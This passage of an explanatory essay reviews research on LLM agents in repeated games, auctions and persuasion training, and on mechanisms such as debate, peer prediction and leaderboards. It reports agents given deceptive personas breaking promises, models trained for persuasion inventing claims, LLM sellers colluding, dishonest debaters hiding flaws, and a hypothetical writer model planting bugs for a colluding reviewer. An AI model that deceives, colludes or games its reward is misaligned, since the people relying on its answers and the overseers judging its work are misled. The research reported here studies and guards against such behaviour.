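In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", each earns 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switched to a different program would earn at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

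Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the open model Kimi K2 write such programs under three sets of instructions. One told it to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a third to use deception where it helped. For each pairing of the resulting agents, they ran ten contests of ten rounds. In each round, both agents saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs played each other for ten moves. They then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

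The winner depended on the game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Plain payoff-maximisers took over in this game from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the forecast depends on the starting shares. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about positions and timing.

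Reading the opponent's code may have contributed little to these results, because the programs used it most in the first round and then relied mainly on the record of play. All three competitors were also the same model, Kimi K2, so the forecast covers which instructions would spread among its users, not competition between different models.

### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended a benchmark from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) to four newer models. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), first in words and then in code. The strategies played prisoner's dilemma matches of 1,000 moves in a tournament that ran 20 times. Zúñiga Bolívar then used the payoffs in a Moran model of 12 agents and simulated it 500 times for each condition, each time until all the agents had the same attitude.

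Aggression did badly when the process started with four agents of each attitude. It took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The evidence that cooperation did best is weaker. Cooperation won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, but in four of those it beat neutrality by two percentage points or less, which is within sampling error.

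With eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind at the start, aggression would win 67% of runs by chance. It won this often:

| Model | Direct request for a strategy | Request disguised as a real-world story | Direct request, then self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

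Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model is the strongest correlate of the outcome. In this table, though, the prompt matters at least as much. Changing it moves Claude's figure by 47 points, while the four models differ by only 24 points when all are given the direct request.

The size of the population matters too. In nine of the 12 payoff tables, cooperative strategies earn more than aggressive ones against every kind of opponent, so the replicator equation predicts that aggression will die out from any mixed population. Claude's self-revised strategies are one of these nine cases, yet aggression still won 59% of the runs in which it began as the majority. The cooperative strategies earned only 6% to 14% more, and chance can easily outweigh that difference in a population of 12.

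Random mistakes also helped aggression. When Zúñiga Bolívar flipped 10% of moves, aggression won more often from an even start in all 12 combinations.

### Opening a communication channel

Mistakes do less damage if players can explain them. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, one of three hidden personas. The neutral persona only maximised its payoff, the benevolent one avoided deceiving or exploiting others, and the deceptive one misled opponents for its own benefit. Each pairing played 15 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages and 15 without. Games lasted 30 rounds, and the researchers flipped 10% of moves at random, so players could not be sure whether an opponent's defection was deliberate.

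Without messages, two neutral agents could get out of sync, with one retaliating just as the other returned to cooperation, until both defected permanently. With messages, they could say that they wanted to start again, and they returned to cooperation after a mutual defection 22% of the time, compared with 9% without messages. Neutral agents could forgive each other with little risk because they broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84%.

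To forecast the long run, the researchers applied the replicator equation to 2,000 bootstrap versions of the payoff table. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the tables and an all-deceptive one in 26%, so more than one outcome was possible. With messages, the deceivers died out and the population moved towards the benevolent persona, which was stable in 70% of the tables. The average payoffs per round explain why:

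| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents earn the least against every opponent, so the forecast that they disappear is fairly secure. The forecast that benevolent agents displace neutral ones is much weaker, because it depends on the difference between payoffs of 2.34 and 2.33. If benevolent agents had earned 2.32 instead, an all-neutral population would also have been stable.

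Even with messages, agents with the winning persona, benevolent, intended to cooperate on only a third of their moves. An all-benevolent population earns 1.90 per agent, compared with 2.33 for an all-neutral one, so selection would lower the average payoff, as it does when hawks spread among doves.

Messages helped deceivers in a four-player game. Each player either harvests apples or cleans up pollution, and the harvest fails if too few players clean. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheated player can stop cooperating with the cheat, but here the others could not stop cleaning without ruining the harvest for themselves.

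*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) also finds poor group outcomes in simulations where users copy the agents of higher earners. Large groups ended up mostly selfish and with low payoffs in all three games, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two of them. One of the models was GPT-5.4 Mini, which Zúñiga Bolívar had found to be the most cooperative of the four newer models. The two studies differ in the game, the group size and the selection rule, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

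### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. Under the replicator equation, it affects only how fast shares change. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' behaviour also stays the same. Five models each played against themselves in 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds, with payoffs multiplied by between 0.01 and 1,000 and prompts in five languages.

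All five models behaved differently at different payoff scales. Grok 4.20 cooperated on between 27% and 91% of moves, depending on the scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37% and 45%. Some models cooperated more as the payoffs grew and others cooperated less, so the average across all five was a poor description of any one model.

Han and colleagues compared this average with an evolutionary model in which the scale of the payoffs does matter. In a population of 100, an agent compares its payoff with another agent's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βλΔ)). Here Δ is the other agent's lead before scaling, λ is the scale and β is the strength of selection, set to 0.1. If the other agent leads by 4, the probability of copying it is 50.1% at a scale of 0.01, 60% at 1 and 98% at 10. Larger payoffs therefore strengthen selection, which favours constant defection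 in this game. At scales of 0.25 and above, constant defectors made up between 45% and 100% of the simulated population, and their share rose with the scale.

Taken together, the language models moved in the opposite direction. Play that resembled constant defection became less common as payoffs grew, and made up 26% to 31% of cases at payoff scales of 0.25 and above. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok accounted for most of this decline, which none of 80 versions of the evolutionary model reproduced.

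Han and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a failed forecast. The evolutionary model describes selection among rules, but the experiment recorded how fixed language models play, without copying those that scored well. In a fair test, scores would have to determine which language models spread.

If a model plays differently when the payoffs are a thousand times larger, a payoff table measured with small stakes may not apply to large ones. A model's instructions can also be an unreliable guide to its behavior. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, and Grok and Qwen3 did so at every scale. A forecaster should therefore check how each type in a table behaves before relying on its label.

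### When competition changes the models themselves

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the results of competition, whereas none of the simulations above changed a model's weights. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

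The paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. For text feedback alone, the win rates against the untrained model and the shares of false or misleading messages were:

| Task and model | Win rate | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
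| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

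The evidence is strongest for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. The sales results are much weaker. Misleading pitches rose from 9 to 13 for Qwen and from 23 to 27 for Llama, which could easily be due to chance. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so becoming more popular does not always require more false claims.

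The audience also affects which harms increase. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. On average, populism and misleading sales pitches again rose, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in simulation. But El and Zou did not train the models on real people's choices, and they note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

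Training directly for persuasion had a larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models were rewarded mainly for how much they raised the probability of conviction reported by another model playing a juror. After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, the smaller model raised this probability by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 before training. Invented claims increased from about one per case to more than six. They also became more common when the models tried to sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

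Wei and colleagues then measured how strongly each of 42 persuasion strategies was associated with success across 8,800 games, controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror's beliefs were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, and training had increased these three the most. The measure is closely related to the covariance in the Price equation, so a forecaster could estimate it before training and use it to predict which strategies will spread. The forecaster would also need to know which strategies the model can most easily learn to use more, because honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with success.

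*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) finds that training a small Qwen model to maximise its own payoff made it more deceptive in bargaining, despite a penalty for moving away from the original model. When both sides trained together, they reached a one-sided outcome that reduced their combined gains. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training towards business goals raised the rate of deception only from 21% to between 23% and 25%, and 50 steps of reinforcement learning made no clear difference.

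### Do the forecasts hold for later models?

Zúñiga Bolívar's study comes closest to testing forecasts on later models, because it set out four hypotheses before analysing the results. One was that newer models would still favour cooperation, which they did. Another was that they would cope better with random mistakes. Mistakes reduced cooperative wins by 6 points on average for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference could be due to chance.

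A stricter test is to use each older model's result as the forecast for its successor. The benchmark has results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, each with three prompts. In runs without random mistakes, the forecasts of how often aggression wins are off by an average of 8 percentage points when the population starts evenly split and 20 points when it starts with an aggressive majority. The largest error is for the direct request with an aggressive majority, where aggression won 66% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini.

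Rankings of companies are no more stable. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) tested older models in a game where players decide how much to give one another. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Claude was the most cooperative in that study and GPT the least. Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models more cooperative than Gemini in every tournament, and GPT-5.4 Mini was later the most cooperative of the four newer models. A forecast that OpenAI's models would be the more cooperative ones would have been wrong in the first of these studies and right in the other two.

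Predictions about how conditions affect the outcome have held up better than predictions about particular models. Shorter matches favoured defectors, as the theory of repeated games implies, and random mistakes also favoured them for every newer model and prompt. But none of these studies compared its forecast with a real population in which users adopted or dropped models based on how well the models did. Such a comparison would also test the assumption that users can see how well other people's models are doing and are willing to switch.

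## Setting the rules so that the wanted systems win

Anyone who dislikes a forecast can try to change the rules of the competition behind it. Mechanism design supplies rules under which honesty is in each participant's interest, but its proofs usually assume that participants already know how to pursue their interests. AI systems in training have to learn this, and may instead learn behavior that doesn't serve their interests.

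### Why a second-price auction rewards honesty

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Take a bidder to whom a painting is worth 10. What this bidder should do depends on the highest rival bid:

- If it is 7, a bid of 10 wins the painting for 7, a gain of 3. Any other bid above 7 brings the same gain, because a bidder's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays. A bid below 7 gives up the gain.
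- If it is 12, a bid of 10 loses and gains nothing. Only a bid above 12 would change the result, and the bidder would then pay 12 for something worth 10.

The same reasoning works for every rival bid, so no other bid does better than a bid of 10. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice, and the second-price auction is incentive compatible no matter what rivals do.

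In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder who values the item at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10. How far below 10 it should bid depends on its rivals. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, in equilibrium each bids two-thirds of its value, which is 6.67 for this bidder.

By the revelation principle, if participants reach some outcome at an equilibrium of any mechanism, a designer can get the same outcome from a mechanism that asks them what they know and makes honest answers an equilibrium. For example, the organiser of the first-price auction could ask for values and then bid two-thirds of each value on the bidder's behalf. If a bidder with a value of 10 reported 9, its bid would be 6 instead of 6.67. It could have made the same bid under the original rules and would have gained nothing by doing so.

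Under the revelation principle, designers can limit their search to mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium, as long as participants know their interests and act on them. The principle assumes an equilibrium and does not show that participants will reach it.

### Auctions between learning algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning algorithms bid against each other in first-price and second-price auctions, with up to a million auctions per run. The item was worth 1 to both algorithms, and they could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After each auction, they learned only whether they had won and what they had gained. Both formats have the same one-shot equilibrium, in which each algorithm bids 0.95. The algorithms reached it in the second-price auction, but in the first-price auction the seller's average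 revenue was only 0.24.

The researchers tested several explanations and found that competitive bidding did not depend on having a dominant strategy. The algorithms also bid competitively when the winner paid a blend of the two bids that was close to the second price, although no strategy is dominant under that rule. The best-supported explanation is that the winner of a first-price auction gains by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's, whereas the winner of a second-price auction saves nothing by bidding less. In first-price auctions, this incentive helps both algorithms drift back to low bids after one of them experiments with a higher one.

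A small change to the rules restored competition. The organiser also revealed the lowest bid that would have won, so the algorithms could calculate what every bid would have earned, and their bids rose close to the equilibrium. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

The result depends on the choice of algorithm. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that the low bids depend on the algorithms' initial estimates. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), Rawat varied many settings at once and found almost no difference between the formats for Q-learning algorithms with fixed values. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders were contextual bandits, which learn the best bid for each situation. First-price auctions earned more when the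 bidders spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as the main advertising systems do. A designer who chose a format based on one class of algorithm could lose revenue if the bidders used another.

### People who mislead their own agents

An auction can be incentive compatible for bidders but not for the people who instruct them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who tell a no-regret bidding agent what an item is worth to them and let it bid in a long series of auctions.

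Suppose two such agents use multiplicative weights in a second-price auction, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of 0.5. The first soon learns to bid above 0.5. The second then loses no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to prefer 0.5 to a lower bid, and its bids spread out between 0 and 0.5. The first agent ends up paying about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would pay if both bid honestly.

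Suppose the first user's true value is only 0.4. An agent told this value would lose to the rival with a value of 0.5. If the user instead tells the agent the item is worth 1, the agent wins nearly every time at an average price of 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 per auction.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if agents of this type settle down in a first-price auction, the one with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value. The user therefore has no reason to lie to the agent, even though a rational bidder in the same auction would bid below their true value. In a second-price auction, a rational bidder does best by bidding honestly, but a user can gain by lying to a learning agent.

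The problem also arises outside auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), two firms use learning agents to choose how much to produce. Each firm gains if it gives its agent a production cost below the true one, but both lose when both do it. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of bonuses for managers, except that the false cost can raise a firm's profit even if it is kept secret, because the rival's agent responds to the extra output without needing information about its cause.

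### Sellers who exploit learning buyers

The organiser can also exploit the participants. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer that nearly always chooses the option with the best record so far, as the multiplicative weights algorithm does. In the paper's example, an item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. With the best fixed price, the seller earns an average of 1/4 per round.

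The seller can do better by giving the item away for 600 rounds and then charging 1. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value:

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer never loses by taking it, so it always does.
- When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second, so its record stays positive until the end.
- When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4, so it gives up after round 800.

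The seller earns 200 between rounds 601 and 800. After that, the buyer pays in half the rounds, which brings the total to 400. With a more elaborate schedule, the seller can earn nearly 600, which is almost everything the item is worth to the buyer.

The buyer still has no regret by the usual definition. When the item was worth 1/2, for instance, its gains and losses cancelled out, and never buying would also have earned zero. Braverman and colleagues give a better learning rule, which also ensures that the buyer would not have done better by acting as if the item were worth less to it. Against a buyer using this rule, the seller can earn at most a negligible amount more per round than it would by charging the best fixed price.

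### Language models as bidders

Language models can read the rules, so they may not need to find the best bid by trial and error. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four models in second-price auctions with three bidders and values of up to $49. They compared sealed bids with a rising price, where each bidder only decides whether to stay in or leave. The two versions choose the same winner and price if everyone plays well. On average, the models stopped this far below their values:

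| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

The rising price makes the right choice easier to see. While the price is below its value, a bidder can't lose money by staying in and is certain to gain nothing by leaving. Laying out the possible payoffs also improved sealed bids, but asking models to think about their opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. When bids improved, the models' written plans did not show a matching gain in understanding, so a designer should judge a rule by what the models do under it, not by how well they explain it.

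These were fairly weak models, chosen because they make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models already bid close to their true values. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bids almost exactly as theory predicts.

Better reasoning also helps models exploit flawed rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied procedures that assign participants to places, such as students to schools. The LLM agents largely reported their preferences honestly when honesty was a dominant strategy. They misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, where listing an ambitious first choice can make a student lose a place at their second choice. They also misreported more under a procedure in which people often feel safe being honest.

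A dominant strategy is best for a bidder acting alone, but bidders can still gain by colluding. If two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10 and 8, the second can agree to bid 1, so that the winner pays 1 instead of 8 and they can share the 7 saved. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages, although they often earned less overall when they did.

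### Debate and the problem of hidden flaws

Some researchers hope to use mechanisms to train AI to be honest on questions too hard for people to judge. In debate, a zero-sum game that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and training rewards the one that a human judge favours.

Honesty should win a debate because a false answer must rest on at least one false step. An honest debater can point to that step and make its opponent defend it in more detail, until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument about a large software change, which might narrow to which version of a library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without reading the code. Irving and colleagues had proved earlier that honesty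 wins such debates if both debaters have unlimited computing power.

When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can hide the flaw in an argument. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which, so the honest debater will probably challenge the wrong range. Such obfuscated arguments also appeared in early debate experiments without anyone designing them.

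Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and an estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. In the example, Bob can give the assertion about each range a one-in-ten chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know which assertion is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, on which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error is about 1 point.

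Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest Alice can secure a positive average payoff against any Bob if she can answer every part of her argument and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if slight doubts about its parts cast only slight doubt on the whole. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to near-certainty that one of them is wrong. They also prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who holds down her average payoff using a limited multiple of her computing power. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so the rules may reject a correct but unstable argument. They have since corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

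It follows that if nearly all the questions have suitable arguments, Alice answers almost every question correctly at any equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers could train debaters with standard methods that converge to such equilibria, but the theorem is only about the equilibria and doesn't show that training large neural networks will converge to one. Zero-sum games do avoid some of the obstacles to reaching Nash equilibrium described earlier. But Go is zero-sum, and repeated training against attackers still failed to make Go programs secure.

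Three features of the protocol could make training difficult:

- The reward for honesty may be tiny. If a 1% doubt about each part can cast up to 4% doubt on the whole, and the argument has three levels below the top, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4⁴, or 1/256. If payoffs vary by about 1 from debate to debate, it takes some 65,000 debates to reduce the standard error to that size.
- Bob's work grows quickly with the number of parts. Going from two parts per step to ten multiplies the theorem's bound on his computation by about 84 million.
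- Developers are meant to read off success from Alice's payoff, but a high payoff is good evidence of honesty only if Bob is close to his best response. Against a poorly trained Bob, a dishonest Alice could earn just as much.

Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs that debate makes judgments on standard datasets more accurate. These signs support using debate to help a judge, but they are weak evidence about where long training would lead, because a debater under training has many more chances to discover arguments that mislead the judge.

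### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards answers without requiring anyone to know the truth. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one language model (the source) answers a question, and a second (the expert) predicts what a third (the target) will answer. The expert predicts once without the source's answer and once with it. The source is rewarded if its answer improves the prediction.

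Suppose the expert gives the target's actual answer a probability of 50% at first and 80% after reading the source's answer. A logarithmic score gives the source ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the source's answer had lowered the probability to 25%, the score would have been −0.69. When the target answers honestly, the source can't raise its expected score by distorting what it knows, because a distorted answer never contains more information than the knowledge behind it. It is therefore an equilibrium for all the models to answer honestly.

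Honest answering is one of several equilibria. If the target usually repeats a popular misconception, the source scores best by helping the expert predict the misconception, and a model that switches to the truth while the others don't loses points. A source that always states the opposite of the truth could also do as well as an honest one, because the expert sees examples of past answers and can learn to reverse them. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium training will reach. Language models learn from similar text and share many mistakes, so training could start closer to a shared error than to the truth. A developer could check for this by including questions with known answers on which the models often make the same mistake.

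### Gaming a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard with commercial stakes. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings. Developers want a high rating, while users want to know which model is best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons. It found that the site let developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

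Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical versions will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

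LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two scores differ by no more than normal statistical error. That is true, but a developer exploits such errors by publishing only its highest score. LMArena has a stronger objection to the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which put the gain from private testing at 50 to 100 points. These figures depend on how much the researchers assumed that versions differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. It adds that any developer may test privately if there is capacity, under a policy published in March 2024.

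New votes remove luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena considers such selection useful because it helps developers find their best models. Whether it helps users depends on how well the votes reflect users' needs. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. He also criticises LMArena's first reply to the paper for ignoring the incentive to enter dozens of models and publish only the best score.

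Access to the site's data may give large companies a further advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

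The paper recommends publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted a milder rule. Under its late 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. If a tested model is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores, but developers can still choose versions that suit the voters' tastes.

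### A checklist for a proposed rule

A designer can test a rule before relying on it:

| Question | Practical test |
|---|---|
| What does the rule measure? | Have experts examine a sample of high scorers closely and count how many have the wanted trait |
| Who can game it? | Pay people to try, acting as competitors, as their owners, as the organiser and as groups that can communicate |
| Do learners reach the intended outcome? | Train the actual systems several times, including from a bad starting point |
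| Will it last as capability grows? | Repeat the tests with stronger competitors and the same judge |

Even simple measurements can fail the first test. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that until October 2026, one of its scores for AI agents counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. The site now uses a language model to detect failures, which should be more accurate, but competitors could try to fool the model. Harris's advice to use bounded, objective criteria avoids that risk, but only for work that a computer can check.

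Suppose a company wants safer software and plans to reward one model, the reviewer, for every bug it reports in code written by another model, the writer. Because the rule counts reports, the company would first have to confirm that the bugs are real. The writer could still help the reviewer by planting bugs that are easy to find, especially if both are copies of one model and training rewards them together. To test for this, the company could start some training runs with a writer that already plants bugs and see whether training removes the habit. It would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because as the writer improves, honest reviewing will turn up fewer bugs and there will be more incentive to keep the reward up by planting them.
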